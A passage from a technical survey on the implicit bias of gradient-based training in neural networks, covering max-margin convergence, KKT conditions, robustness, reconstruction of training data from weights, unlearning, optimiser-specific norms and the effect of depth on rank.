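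This example assumes a perfectly symmetric start, but a nearly symmetric start gives the same result in practice. At depth 3, gradient flow keeps the difference between the inverses of the two coordinates' weights constant. If one weight starts at 1 and the other at 0.99, the second levels off at 99 while the first grows without bound, so the predictor is sparse in the limit. But by the time the first weight is twice the second, the network's score is already about one million, and no real training run reaches a score that high.

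Except for the two-neuron ReLU example, the other negative results also rely on a chosen starting point. Vardi and colleagues did not estimate how often a random start would lead to the same outcome in those cases.

Optimality within a single layer still holds at every depth. If all the other layers of a linear network stay fixed, the constraints are linear in the remaining layer, and the KKT conditions make that layer globally optimal. Any improvement then requires changing at least two layers at once. In ReLU networks, each layer is at least locally optimal if all neurons from that layer onward have non-zero inputs. This guarantee is weak, and the two-neuron example also satisfies it, since neither $w_2$ nor $v_2$ helps while the other is zero.

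### Data for which the limit is known

Earlier proofs that training reaches the largest margin required extremely wide networks. Chizat and Bach's theorem applies to infinitely wide networks, and Ji and Telgarsky's extension to finite networks requires a width exponential in the input dimension. Results for networks of ordinary width instead make assumptions about the data.

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, assume that any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and that any two with different labels have a zero or negative one. They train a two-layer ReLU network by gradient flow from small, balanced weights. Let $w_+$ be the shortest vector that gives every positive example a score of at least 1, and let $w_-$ be the shortest one that does so for every negative example. If the support vectors of each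 class span the input space, then for almost all such datasets the network converges in direction to

$$f(x)=a\,\sigma(w_+\cdot x)-b\,\sigma(w_-\cdot x),\qquad a,b\ge0 .$$

With $p$ hidden neurons, this happens with probability at least $1-2^{-p}$. However wide the network is, only two kinds of neuron remain.

The proof follows training from the beginning. While the weights are tiny, the outputs are close to zero and every example has the same weight in the gradient. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight then turns toward a local maximum of

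$$G(\omega)=\sum_n y_n\,\sigma(\omega\cdot x_n)$$

over unit vectors $\omega$, unless it becomes inactive on every example. One with a negative outgoing weight turns toward a local minimum. Orthogonally separable data leave only one maximum and one minimum. A neuron that has turned toward the maximum is active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and it stays that way. From then on the network consists of two separate linear networks, one for each class, to which the theorems about linear networks apply.

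The two-example problem does not satisfy this assumption, because its inputs have the same label but a negative inner product. Here $G$ has three local maxima, along $x_1$, along $x_2$ and straight up, and the first neuron gets stuck at the vertical one. Neurons that head for $x_1$ or $x_2$ grow about twice as fast at first. A wide network that starts near zero would almost certainly contain some of each, so it is much less likely to end at the poor solution.

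Phuong and Lampert also trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 500 orthogonally separable points in 20 dimensions, using SGD and small initial weights. The first weight matrix ended with only two singular values visibly above zero, and most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction. The weight matrices of a four-layer residual network also ended with rank two, but no theorem covers that case. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* proves that two-layer networks trained on orthogonally separable data also show neural collapse, a symmetric arrangement of the features of different classes.

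Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, study a different kind of data. Their datasets are linearly separable and symmetric, so that whenever $x$ is a training input, $-x$ is one too, with the opposite label. The activation is the leaky ReLU $\phi(z)=\max(z,\alpha z)$ with $0<\alpha<1$. Take any such network and replace each neuron $(v,w)$ by the pair $(v,w)/\sqrt2$ and $(-v,-w)/\sqrt2$. The parameter norm stays the same and the output becomes

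$$\tfrac12\big(f(x)-f(-x)\big).$$

The new score on $x$ is the average of the old scores on $x$ and $-x$, so the margin cannot fall. Since $\phi(z)-\phi(-z)=(1+\alpha)z$, the new function is linear. A linear classifier therefore achieves the largest margin, and Lyu and colleagues prove that every network with the largest margin is linear.

KKT points with smaller margins and curved boundaries also exist for some symmetric data, so the margin theorem alone does not determine where training ends up. Lyu and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, gradient flow from a small enough random start still reaches the largest margin with probability at least $1-2^{-(m-1)}$ for $m$ neurons, or 99.8% for ten neurons. On symmetric data $G$ is linear, so all neurons first line up along one axis, and the network then behaves as if it had only two neurons.

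Three extra examples are enough to break this result. For any linearly separable dataset, let $w^*$ be the unit vector of the max-margin linear classifier and $w_\perp$ a unit vector perpendicular to it. Lyu and colleagues add positive examples at $Hw^*$, $\epsilon w^*+Kw_\perp$ and $\epsilon w^*-Kw_\perp$, with $H$ and $K$ large and $\epsilon$ small. The example at $Hw^*$ dominates the early gradient and aligns every neuron with the axis of $w^*$. With high probability, training from a small initialization ends at a network that computes $\tfrac12\phi(w^*\cdot x)$. As in the two-example problem, this network fits two nearly opposite inputs, here the other two added examples, with a direction almost perpendicular to both, so their scores are very small. Two neurons pointing along $w_\perp$ and $-w_\perp$ could give both of them scores proportional to $K$.

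### Nearly orthogonal data and linear boundaries

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, analyse two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal inputs, with the outgoing weights fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. With $\gamma$ for the slope on negative inputs, they require

$$R_{\min}^2\;\ge\;\frac{3R^2n}{\gamma^3}\,\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j| ,$$

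where $R_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest input and $R$ is the ratio of the longest to the shortest. For Gaussian inputs, the dimension has to grow at least like $n^2$. The constant is large: with ten examples and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the condition needs several hundred thousand dimensions.

Under this condition gradient flow from any start drives the loss to zero, and the max-margin problem has a single KKT point, which is its global optimum. At that point every training example has a margin of exactly 1. All neurons with a positive outgoing weight share the same incoming weights $p$, and all those with a negative one share the same $r$, so the weight matrix has rank at most two. If there are $m_1$ neurons of the first kind and $m_2$ of the second, the network computes

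$$f(x)=\phi\Big(\tfrac{m_1}{\sqrt m}\,p\cdot x\Big)-\phi\Big(\tfrac{m_2}{\sqrt m}\,r\cdot x\Big).$$

Because $\phi$ is strictly increasing, $f(x)$ is positive exactly when the first argument exceeds the second. The decision boundary is therefore a hyperplane, even though the network is nonlinear. This reasoning fails for the ordinary ReLU, which is constant for negative inputs, and Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary need not be linear for ReLU networks.

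The margin in input space may still be smaller than the maximum, by a factor of up to $2/(1+\gamma)$ if the network has equal numbers of each kind of neuron. For $\gamma=0.1$, this factor is 1.82.

Frei and colleagues study gradient descent with finite steps on networks with a smoothed leaky ReLU. They measure the stable rank of the weight matrix, which is the squared ratio of its Frobenius norm to its largest singular value. At random initialisation, the stable rank is on the order of the matrix's smaller dimension. If the initial weights are small enough, a single step reduces it to a constant, and it stays bounded for the rest of training. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the bound to ordinary ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal data and shows that the normalised margins of all training examples become equal.

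On CIFAR-10, whose images are far from nearly orthogonal, the stable rank depended strongly on the scale of the initial weights. Frei and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons and biases by SGD. With the default initialisation, the stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With initial weights 50 times smaller, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose again only when training and test accuracy began to diverge. Accuracy was essentially the same in both runs.

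A linear boundary helps when the classes are two Gaussian clouds around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, because the best classifier is then linear. But when positive examples cluster around $\pm\mu_1$ and negative ones around $\pm\mu_2$, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ perpendicular and equally long, every linear classifier has a test error of 50%. A two-layer network can represent a boundary that separates these clusters, but if the dimension is high enough relative to the number of examples, noise makes the training set linearly separable. Gradient flow then provably reaches the global optimum of the max-margin problem but classifies new examples no better than chance, so reaching the largest margin does not guarantee generalisation.

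### Small perturbations that flip every example

The KKT conditions also make predictions that do not depend on whether the limit is an optimum. In a two-layer network, away from the kinks, the condition on each neuron's incoming weights is

$$w_j=v_j\sum_{n\,:\,w_j\cdot x_n+b_j>0}\lambda_n\,y_n\,x_n ,$$

where $b_j$ is the neuron's bias, if it has one, and $\lambda_n$ is zero unless example $n$ has the smallest margin. Every neuron is a weighted sum of training inputs.

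Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used this equation to study adversarial examples, which are inputs that a tiny change causes a network to misclassify. A simple case shows the mechanism. Take $m$ orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt d$, half from each class, and a network without biases. The max-margin solution needs only one neuron per class:

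$$f(x)=\sigma(u_+\cdot x)-\sigma(u_-\cdot x),\qquad u_\pm=\frac1d\sum_{y_i=\pm1}x_i .$$

Subtracting $z=\eta\sum_iy_ix_i$ from any positive example lowers the input of the first neuron from 1 to $1-\eta m/2$ and raises that of the second from 0 to $\eta m/2$. The two are equal at $\eta=1/m$, where $z$ has length $\sqrt{d/m}$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $m=2{,}500$, that length is 2, while the examples have length 100 and are 141 apart. Subtracting a slightly longer $z$ flips the prediction for every positive example, and adding it flips the prediction for every negative one.

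A much more robust network gives each example its own neuron $\sigma(2x_i\cdot x/d-1)$, with outgoing weight $y_i$. The neuron's input is 1 on its own example and $-1$ on all the others, so no prediction on a training example changes until the perturbation reaches a length of 50. But without biases, fitting the 1,250 positive examples with one neuron each would take about 35 times the squared norm of using the single neuron $u_+$. Sharing a neuron therefore keeps the norm smaller, but it makes the network less robust because many tiny changes to the input add up in that neuron.

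Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove this for every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network with biases, whatever its width and starting weights. The inputs must have length $\sqrt d$ and be nearly orthogonal, each class must make up at least a fraction $c$ of the data, and

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3\,(\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j|+1)} .$$

A perturbation of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$ then flips the predicted labels of all the training examples. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it transfers between networks, as adversarial examples often do in practice. The bound on dataset size is restrictive, but it can apply to the number of examples with the smallest margin rather than to the total number. In experiments, the same perturbation also flipped the labels of almost all examples in datasets much larger than the input dimension, and the length required did not change with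 the width of the network.

Smorodinsky and colleagues cite two further results from 2023, by Frei and others and by Melamed and others, that give settings where gradient flow ends at KKT points whose robustness is provably below the best possible. They also cite a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data when the ReLU is replaced by a polynomial variant. The effect of a large parameter margin on robustness therefore depends on the data and the activation.

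Even when the limit is the most robust network, training may not get close to it. In the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the boundary's distance from its best position shrinks like $C/\log t$, where $t$ is training time. In about 10% of their successful runs, $C$ was at least 1, so bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position would take at least roughly $e^{100} \approx 10^{43}$ units of training time.

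### Traces of the training data in the weights

If the weights are a sum of gradients at training examples, they contain information about those examples. In 2022 Haim and others used the KKT equation to recover dozens of training images, almost pixel for pixel, from the weights of trained binary classifiers. Buzaglo and others extended this to classifiers with several classes in 2023, and Oz and others to transfer learning in 2024. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues note in *ImpMIA* (2026) that all these reconstructions are limited to datasets of at most a few thousand examples, and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

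Golbari and colleagues use the equation for the easier task of identifying which examples in a known pool a network was trained on. They fit one coefficient per candidate so that the weighted sum of gradients comes as close as possible to the trained weights. Training examples tend to receive larger coefficients. In theory, this should hold only for those near the decision boundary, since $\lambda_n$ should be zero for all others. On three image benchmarks, the method outperformed earlier ones when only the weights and the pool were available. It also worked on non-homogeneous architectures, which the margin theorem does not cover.

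These results are good evidence that the equation holds approximately after training of ordinary length, even though the known bounds on convergence are far too weak to guarantee it. They are not evidence that training finds the largest margin, because the equation holds at every KKT point, including the poor one in the two-example problem. Nor do they always reflect implicit bias. Suppose training includes weight decay with strength $\mu$ and ends where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Then

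$$\mu\,\theta=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_n|\ell'(q_n)|\,y_n\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_n),$$

which has the same form, with $|\ell'(q_n)|/\mu$ in place of $\lambda_n$. For a network trained with weight decay, the explicit penalty is enough to explain why the weights are a sum of gradients.

The equation also suggests how to remove the influence of a single training example $r$, by deleting its term $\lambda_r\,y_r\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_r)$ from the sum. A gradient ascent step on that example's loss subtracts a multiple of $y_r\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_r)$, so the right step size removes the term exactly. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that one such step leaves a network close in direction to an approximate KKT point for the remaining data. The proof covers linear classifiers and two-layer ReLU networks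 with fixed outgoing weights, trained on nearly orthogonal inputs. For linear classifiers, the result is also close to what retraining without the example would give, because the max-margin solution is unique. A ReLU network can have several KKT points, so the step may leave it close to a different one from the one retraining would reach.

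## 2019 to 2026: finite step sizes, bias terms, skip connections and other optimisers

For ReLU networks, the margin theorem of Lyu and Li assumes exact homogeneity, infinitely small steps and plain gradient descent. Practitioners usually train networks with biases and skip connections, using finite steps and an optimiser such as Adam. Since 2019 several groups have relaxed these assumptions, mostly one at a time.

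### Networks that mix depths

Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, studied networks whose output is a sum of homogeneous parts of different order, each with its own weights. To produce a score of $q$, a part of order $\alpha$ needs weights with a squared norm proportional to $q^{2/\alpha}$. The deepest part can therefore produce very large outputs with the smallest weight norm, as in the linear residual networks of Dai and colleagues.

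Nacson and colleagues study networks that combine parts of different depths. They prove that, as the limit on the norm grows, the solution that minimises the loss within that limit keeps the shallowest part as small as possible, and drops it entirely if the deeper parts can classify the data alone. They conjecture that the same then happens to the next shallowest part. The proof covers minimisers, not gradient descent, and it excludes residual networks, whose shallow and deep paths share weights.

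The same effect recovers the standard SVM, whose objective leaves out the intercept. If the intercept is the square of a weight, it has order 2 while $w\cdot x$ has order 1, so in the limit only $\|w\|^2$ counts. (A square cannot be negative, but a product of two weights can, and it has the same order.)

Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found a similar priority in gradient flow itself. In a quasi-homogeneous network, each parameter $\theta_i$ has its own rate $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that multiplying every $\theta_i$ by $e^{\alpha\lambda_i}$ multiplies the output by $e^\alpha$. In a homogeneous network of order $L$, all the rates are $1/L$. In a two-layer ReLU network with an output bias, doubling the output bias and multiplying every other parameter by $\sqrt2$ doubles the output, so the output bias has rate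 1 and the others have rate $\tfrac12$.

As the scores grow, the parameters with the highest rate come to dominate the norm. Kunin and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges, after suitable rescaling, to a KKT point of a max-margin problem in which only those parameters count toward the norm. Those parameters are the output bias alone in the two-layer example, and the weights and bias of the last layer in the image classifier ResNet-18. The proof assumes that the loss becomes low enough, that the rescaled parameters converge, and that no parameter setting can classify the data without the highest-rate parameters.

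A classifier can be fragile when gradient flow minimises the norm of only some of its parameters. Suppose two discs of radius $r$ in the plane have opposite labels and are centred at $(0.87,0.5)$ and its negative. In a plain linear classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, gradient flow leaves a gap of $1-r$ between the boundary and each disc. If $w_2$ is instead a product of several weights, the limit minimises only $|w_1|$. At $r=0.9$, the gap is 0.100 for the plain classifier and 0.098 for the other. At $r=0.51$, where the discs are further apart, the gaps are 0.49 and 0.15. The second coordinate alone can then almost separate the discs, so $w_1$ shrinks nearly to zero and the boundary comes close to both discs.

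The theorem no longer applies once the second coordinate suffices. In a three-dimensional simulation, the unnecessary weight disappeared and the same pattern repeated among the remaining weights, which led Kunin and colleagues to a conjecture much like that of Nacson and colleagues. They also show that if the last hidden layer is normalised and the network is expressive enough, every global optimum of the corresponding multiclass problem exhibits neural collapse. However, gradient flow may still stop at a KKT point without neural collapse.

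### Nearly homogeneous networks

Neither result covers GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is only approximately homogeneous. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, measure how far a network departs from Euler's identity $\theta\cdot\nabla f=Mf$, which holds for homogeneous networks of order $M$. They call a network near-$M$-homogeneous if

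$$\big|\theta\cdot\nabla f(\theta;x)-M f(\theta;x)\big|\le p'(\|\theta\|)$$

for some polynomial $p(s)=\sum_i a_is^i$ of degree at most $M$ with non-negative coefficients, and if similar polynomials bound the output and its gradient. The error then grows at most like $\|\theta\|^{M-1}$, while the output can grow like $\|\theta\|^M$. In a two-layer network with output bias $c$, the left side is $|c|$, which never exceeds $\|\theta\|$, so $p(s)=s^2/2$ works.

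The total training loss must at some time fall below $e^{-p_a(\|\theta\|)}$, where

$$p_a(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\frac{(i+1)\,a_{i+1}}{M-i}\,s^i+\frac{a_1}{M-\frac12}.$$

For a homogeneous network, $p_a$ is zero and the threshold is 1, as before. With the output bias, the threshold is $e^{-\|\theta\|}$, which is 0.0067 at norm 5 and 0.000045 at norm 10. A loss below this threshold means every score exceeds $\|\theta\|$ and hence $|c|$, so the network would still classify every example correctly if its output bias were removed.

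This argument holds generally. Let $f_H(\theta;x)$ be the limit of $f(r\theta;x)/r^M$ as $r\to\infty$, the part of the network that dominates at large norm. Cai and colleagues prove that $f$ and $f_H$ differ by at most $p_a(\|\theta\|)$, so below the threshold $f_H$ alone fits the training set. For the network with an output bias, their theorem therefore applies when the network can fit the training set without the bias, and Kunin and colleagues' theorem applies when it cannot.

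Under gradient flow, three things follow once the loss is below the threshold:

- The modified margin $\big(\log(1/\mathcal L)-p_a(\|\theta\|)\big)/\|\theta\|^M$ increases, and its ratio to the normalised margin tends to 1.
- The norm goes to infinity and the direction converges.
- The limit is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem for $f_H$.

The first two conclusions apply to ReLU networks. The third requires a continuously differentiable network whose gradients approach those of $f_H$, which forces $f_H$ to be smooth too. This rules out ReLU. It also rules out GELU, which behaves like ReLU when its input is scaled up, but it allows squared ReLU.

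Fully connected networks with biases are near-homogeneous, and so are the standard VGG image classifiers. ResNets and DenseNets qualify without batch normalisation. Softmax attention and normalisation layers do not, so the theorem does not reach standard transformers. In a residual block $x+W_2\sigma(W_1x)$, only the second term grows with the weights, so $f_H$ is the same network with the skip connections removed. (This is the limit of large norm at a fixed depth, and the limit of large depth is a separate matter.)

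If $f_H$ can fit the data, some weights satisfy the loss condition, but training is not guaranteed to find them. Cai and colleagues prove that training finds such weights in one case, a two-layer leaky ReLU network with skip connections, trained from zero initialisation on symmetric data.

### Steps that make the loss oscillate

Classical analysis assumes that the step size is small relative to the curvature of the loss. On a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so gradient descent diverges once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Cohen and others reported in 2021 that gradient descent often trains neural networks successfully with the curvature near $2/\eta$. The loss then fluctuates from step to step but decreases in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

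Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that gradient descent for logistic regression on separable data converges to the max-margin direction with any constant step size, however large. The rates are the usual $1/t$ for the loss and $1/\log t$ for the direction, but the constants can grow exponentially with the step size. They assume that the support vectors span the data and all have positive multipliers.

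The exponential loss behaves very differently at large steps. Suppose the data are the points $(0.2,1)$ and $(0.2,-1)$, both with label $+1$, so the max-margin direction is $(1,0)$. Gradient descent starts from $w=(0,1)$ with step size 4. The table shows $w_2$, which should become negligible relative to $w_1$ if gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction.

| Step | $w_2$ with the logistic loss | $w_2$ with the exponential loss |
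|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.85 | −8.4 |
| 2 | 0.74 | about 10,900 |

The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so an overshoot stays bounded, and $w_2$ settles as $w_1$ grows. With the exponential loss, an overshoot produces a much larger gradient, which causes a larger overshoot in the other direction. Wu and colleagues prove that in examples like this one the exponential loss goes to infinity.

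Large steps can also speed up training. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Wu and others for logistic regression, where a step size proportional to the planned number of steps $T$ reduces the loss to roughly $1/T^2$. A companion result from the same year, by Cai and others, covers smooth two-layer networks that are nearly homogeneous of order 1, so in effect only one layer trains. Its guarantee that the oscillations end also requires linearly separable inputs and an activation whose slope stays away from zero.

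### A ReLU network that keeps crossing a kink

The three-point problem of Nguyen and colleagues meets neither of those last two conditions. The inputs are $-1$, 0 and 1, with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, and the network is

$$f(x)=\sigma(wx+b)+\sigma(-wx+b)+g .$$

Every perfect classifier has $|w|>|b|$. If gradient descent with a constant step size stays in this region, $(|w|,b,g)$ converges in direction to $(2,0,-1)$, which gives the max-margin classifier $2|x|-1$, whose boundary lies halfway between the classes. Gradient descent stays in the region if it starts there with a step size of at most $|w|/2$, even if that step size is above $2/\lambda$.

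At $b=0$ the middle example lies exactly on the kink of both ReLUs. During training $b$ fluctuates around zero, so both neurons keep switching on and off for this example. Within each activation pattern, training is logistic regression, but the effective inputs change with the pattern. The proof has to handle this switching all the way to the limit.

A tiny loss is poor evidence that the direction of the weights has converged, because a single loss spike can bring the loss down very quickly while the margin is still far from its maximum. From $(w,b,g)=(0.2,0.1,-0.1)$ with a step size of 256, the loss rises from 1.94 to 96 after one step and falls to about $10^{-14}$ after the second. The normalised margin is then only 0.11, compared with a maximum of 0.45, and the gradient is so small that further steps of this size hardly change the direction of the weights.

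The analysis keeps the outgoing weights fixed and ties the two incoming weights together. If the incoming weights are independent, even gradient flow can leave the region of perfect classifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues prove only that the loss converges when training starts close to the max-margin direction. They also trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on two MNIST digits, and its activation patterns were still changing late in training.

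Gradient flow on deep ReLU networks is known to keep the margin above some positive value once the loss is low, and to converge in direction. These results prove neither fact for finite steps, and Schechtman and Schreuder had to assume the first. Cai and colleagues prove both for gradient descent with any step size $\eta$, provided the loss first falls below a threshold that shrinks like $1/\eta$, but they require bounds on second derivatives that ReLU networks don't satisfy.

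### How the optimiser changes the norm

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. Steepest descent generalises this to any other measure of length. Sign gradient descent is the case where length means the largest absolute change in any weight. Every weight then moves by the same amount, and the sign of its gradient determines the direction.

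For a linear classifier with the single example $(1,\tfrac23)$ and label $+1$, the gradient has the same sign in both coordinates throughout training, so sign gradient descent from zero moves along $(1,1)$. The table compares its margin-1 solution with the two already known for this example.

| Method | Norm | Max-margin solution |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute values, $L_1$ | $(1,0)$ |
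| Gradient descent | Euclidean, $L_2$ | $(\tfrac{9}{13},\tfrac{6}{13})$ |
| Sign gradient descent | Largest absolute value, $L_\infty$ | $(\tfrac35,\tfrac35)$ |

The second and third classifiers disagree on the input $(1,-1.2)$, to which they give scores of 0.14 and $-0.12$.

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the margin theorem to steepest descent in any norm, with infinitely small steps. The extended theorem covers homogeneous ReLU networks and keeps the original condition on the loss. The paper's proof that the smoothed margin never decreases is shorter than Lyu and Li's, which worked only for the Euclidean norm because it relied on perpendicular components.

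Let $s$ be the speed of the weights in the chosen norm. The loss falls at rate $s^2$, and the norm of the weights grows at a rate of at most $s$. Euler's identity gives $L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)\le-\theta\cdot\nabla\mathcal L\le s\,\|\theta\|$. Combining these,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{s^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}\;\ge\;\frac{L\,s}{\|\theta\|}\;\ge\;L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\| ,$$

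so $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|^L$ cannot fall. Every limit point of the direction is that of a KKT point of the max-margin problem in the chosen norm. Whether the direction converges for norms other than the Euclidean one is left open.

Tsilivis and colleagues found that a larger margin in the right norm did little for accuracy in their experiments. They generated labels with a sparse ReLU network, a task that should favour coordinate descent, and some of its runs generalised well. But when they ran gradient descent until it fitted the data and then switched to coordinate descent, accuracy hardly improved. They conclude that the early phase of training probably matters more here than the late growth of the margin.

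### Adam and Muon

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, separately for each weight. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to the gradient's sign. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, typically $10^{-8}$. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, it dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues saw both phases in two-layer networks trained on MNIST digits. The $L_\infty$ margin increased first, then fell somewhat as the $L_2$ margin grew. This second phase appeared only at a loss below $10^{-7}$, and most training runs would end before reaching it.

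Muon, an optimiser from 2024, computes each weight matrix's update by taking a running average of its gradient and setting all the average's non-zero singular values to 1. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that Adam's limit direction is that of a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem for the $L_\infty$ norm. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. The Adam result omits the small constant usually added to the denominator of the update. Both results assume that the direction converges with a positive margin and that the network is continuously differentiable, as it is with squared ReLU.

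The learning rate must also shrink faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, but its integral must still diverge. At exactly that rate, the norm could grow like $t^{1/L}$ and the scores like $t$, so the gradient would shrink by a constant factor per unit of time and the running average would always lag behind it. Depth makes the condition stricter, because the learning rate must fall faster than $t^{-0.5}$ at order 2 but faster than $t^{-0.9}$ at order 10.

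In experiments on 2,048 MNIST images, gradient descent, sign-based methods and Muon each achieved the largest margin in their own norm, with both ReLU and squared ReLU. The proof would extend to ReLU if each neuron eventually stopped switching on and off on the training examples. In the ReLU runs the neurons did not seem to stop, which agrees with the late switching that Nguyen and colleagues observed.

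The effect of depth on the minimum-norm predictor also depends on the norm. In a diagonal network, each $w_i$ is a product of $L$ weights, at least one of which must have absolute value $|w_i|^{1/L}$ or more. The smallest possible $L_\infty$ norm of the parameters is therefore $(\max_i|w_i|)^{1/L}$, which ranks the predictors in the same order at every depth. Depth therefore doesn't create the preference for sparse predictors that it creates under the Euclidean norm.

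The same holds for Muon's norm in fully connected linear networks, where the smallest possible value among weights with the same product is the $L$-th root of the product's largest singular value. At every depth, this minimum is smaller for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 than for a rank-one matrix with singular value 1.8. Under the Euclidean norm, the minimum is smaller for the rank-one matrix from depth 2 on.

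## 2022: the limit of very large depth

In a fully connected linear network with several outputs, the smallest squared parameter norm needed to represent a matrix, divided by the depth, tends to the rank of that matrix as the depth grows. Two papers from 2022 examine how much of this connection between norm and rank holds with ReLUs between the layers. One is about the rank of the weight matrices, and the other defines a rank for the function the whole network computes.

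### A rank-one layer that training misses

Engineers had found that replacing a trained network's weight matrices with low-rank approximations reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) asked whether gradient flow provably produces weight matrices that are close to low rank, and they began with a case where it does not.

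The network $V\sigma(Wx)$ has a two-dimensional input, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and must fit two training examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$, under the squared loss. If the two target vectors are linearly independent, $V$ must have rank 2, but $W$ can have rank 1. For example, the first row of $W$ can be $x_1/\|x_1\|-x_2/\|x_2\|$ and the second row its negative. Each neuron is then active on exactly one training input, and a suitable $V$ fits both targets. This works whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ point in different directions.

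Suppose now that inputs and targets have length 1 and that the angle $\varphi$ between the inputs is more than 90 and less than 180 degrees. Suppose also that each neuron's outgoing weight vector starts shorter than $\tfrac12$, and its incoming weight vector starts shorter than both $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\cos\tfrac{\varphi}{2}$. Timor and colleagues prove that if gradient flow then reaches zero loss, $W$ has rank 2.

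This is because a neuron active only on $x_1$ has a gradient proportional to $x_1$, so it can move only along that direction. If the initial weights are small, it ends up pointing roughly toward $x_1$, and the other neuron toward $x_2$. A rank-one $W$ would need rows in exactly opposite directions, but the inputs are less than 180 degrees apart.

They also show that $W$ need not be close to rank one. If the outgoing weights start at zero and the incoming weights are small and random, then with probability at least $2(\varphi/2\pi)^2$, with $\varphi$ in radians, training fits the data with two rows that are neither very short nor nearly parallel. At 120 degrees, this probability is at least 22%. How far $W$ is from rank one depends on the data. If each neuron is active on its own input, the rows of $W$ become $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the limit of small initialization, and the stable rank is $2/(1+|\cos\varphi|)$.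 The stable rank is then 1.33 at 120 degrees but only 1.01 at 170 degrees.

For their experiment they chose inputs about 90.6 degrees apart, where the formula gives 1.98. They ran gradient descent 288 times, with starting weights of length $10^{-4}$ and three million steps per run. In 79 runs the loss fell below $10^{-4}$, and in all of these the weight matrices had a stable rank close to 2. (Many of the others probably failed because a neuron started out inactive on both inputs.)

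The targets in this experiment were perpendicular, and in that case the rank-two solution also has the smallest parameter norm. Its squared norm is 4, whereas the smallest squared norm with a rank-one $W$ is $4/\sin(\varphi/2)$, or about 5.7. Minimising the norm can therefore by itself rule out a low-rank first layer at depth 2.

### Spreading a fixed cost over more layers

Greater depth changes which weights are cheapest. Suppose that a ReLU network of depth $k$ with one output fits a dataset with non-negative targets, and that each of its weight matrices has a Frobenius norm of at most $B$. Suppose also that some example has an input of length at most 1 and a target of at least 1. Timor and colleagues consider the exact fit of smallest parameter norm among networks of a larger depth $L$ that are at least as wide. They prove that its weight matrices satisfy

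$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_F}\;\ge\;B^{-k/L}.$$

The ratio on the left equals 1 for a matrix of rank one and is smaller for every other matrix. Its inverse square is the stable rank. As $L$ grows, the bound tends to 1.

The proof constructs a network of depth $L$ from the shallow one by multiplying each of the shallow network's $k$ matrices by $B^{-(L-k)/L}$, which reduces their norms to at most $B^{k/L}$, and then appending $L-k$ layers that each have a single neuron with weight $B^{k/L}$. The factors cancel, and the extra ReLUs leave the non-negative outputs unchanged, so the deep network still fits the data. In the minimum-norm network, all layers have the same Frobenius norm. Since its total norm cannot exceed that of the constructed network, each layer has norm at most $B^{k/L}$. Because the minimum-norm network maps an input of length at most 1 to an output of at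 least 1, the product of its layers' largest singular values is at least 1, and so is their average. Dividing this average by the layers' Frobenius norm gives the bound.

With $k=3$ and $B=4$, the average ratio is at least 0.66 at depth 10, 0.87 at depth 30 and 0.96 at depth 100. An average close to 1 still allows some layers to be far from rank one, but it limits how many. At any depth, the amounts by which the ratios fall short of 1 add up to at most $k\log B$, which is about 4.2 here. A matrix with a stable rank of 2 or more falls short by at least 0.29, so at most 14 layers can have a stable rank that high.

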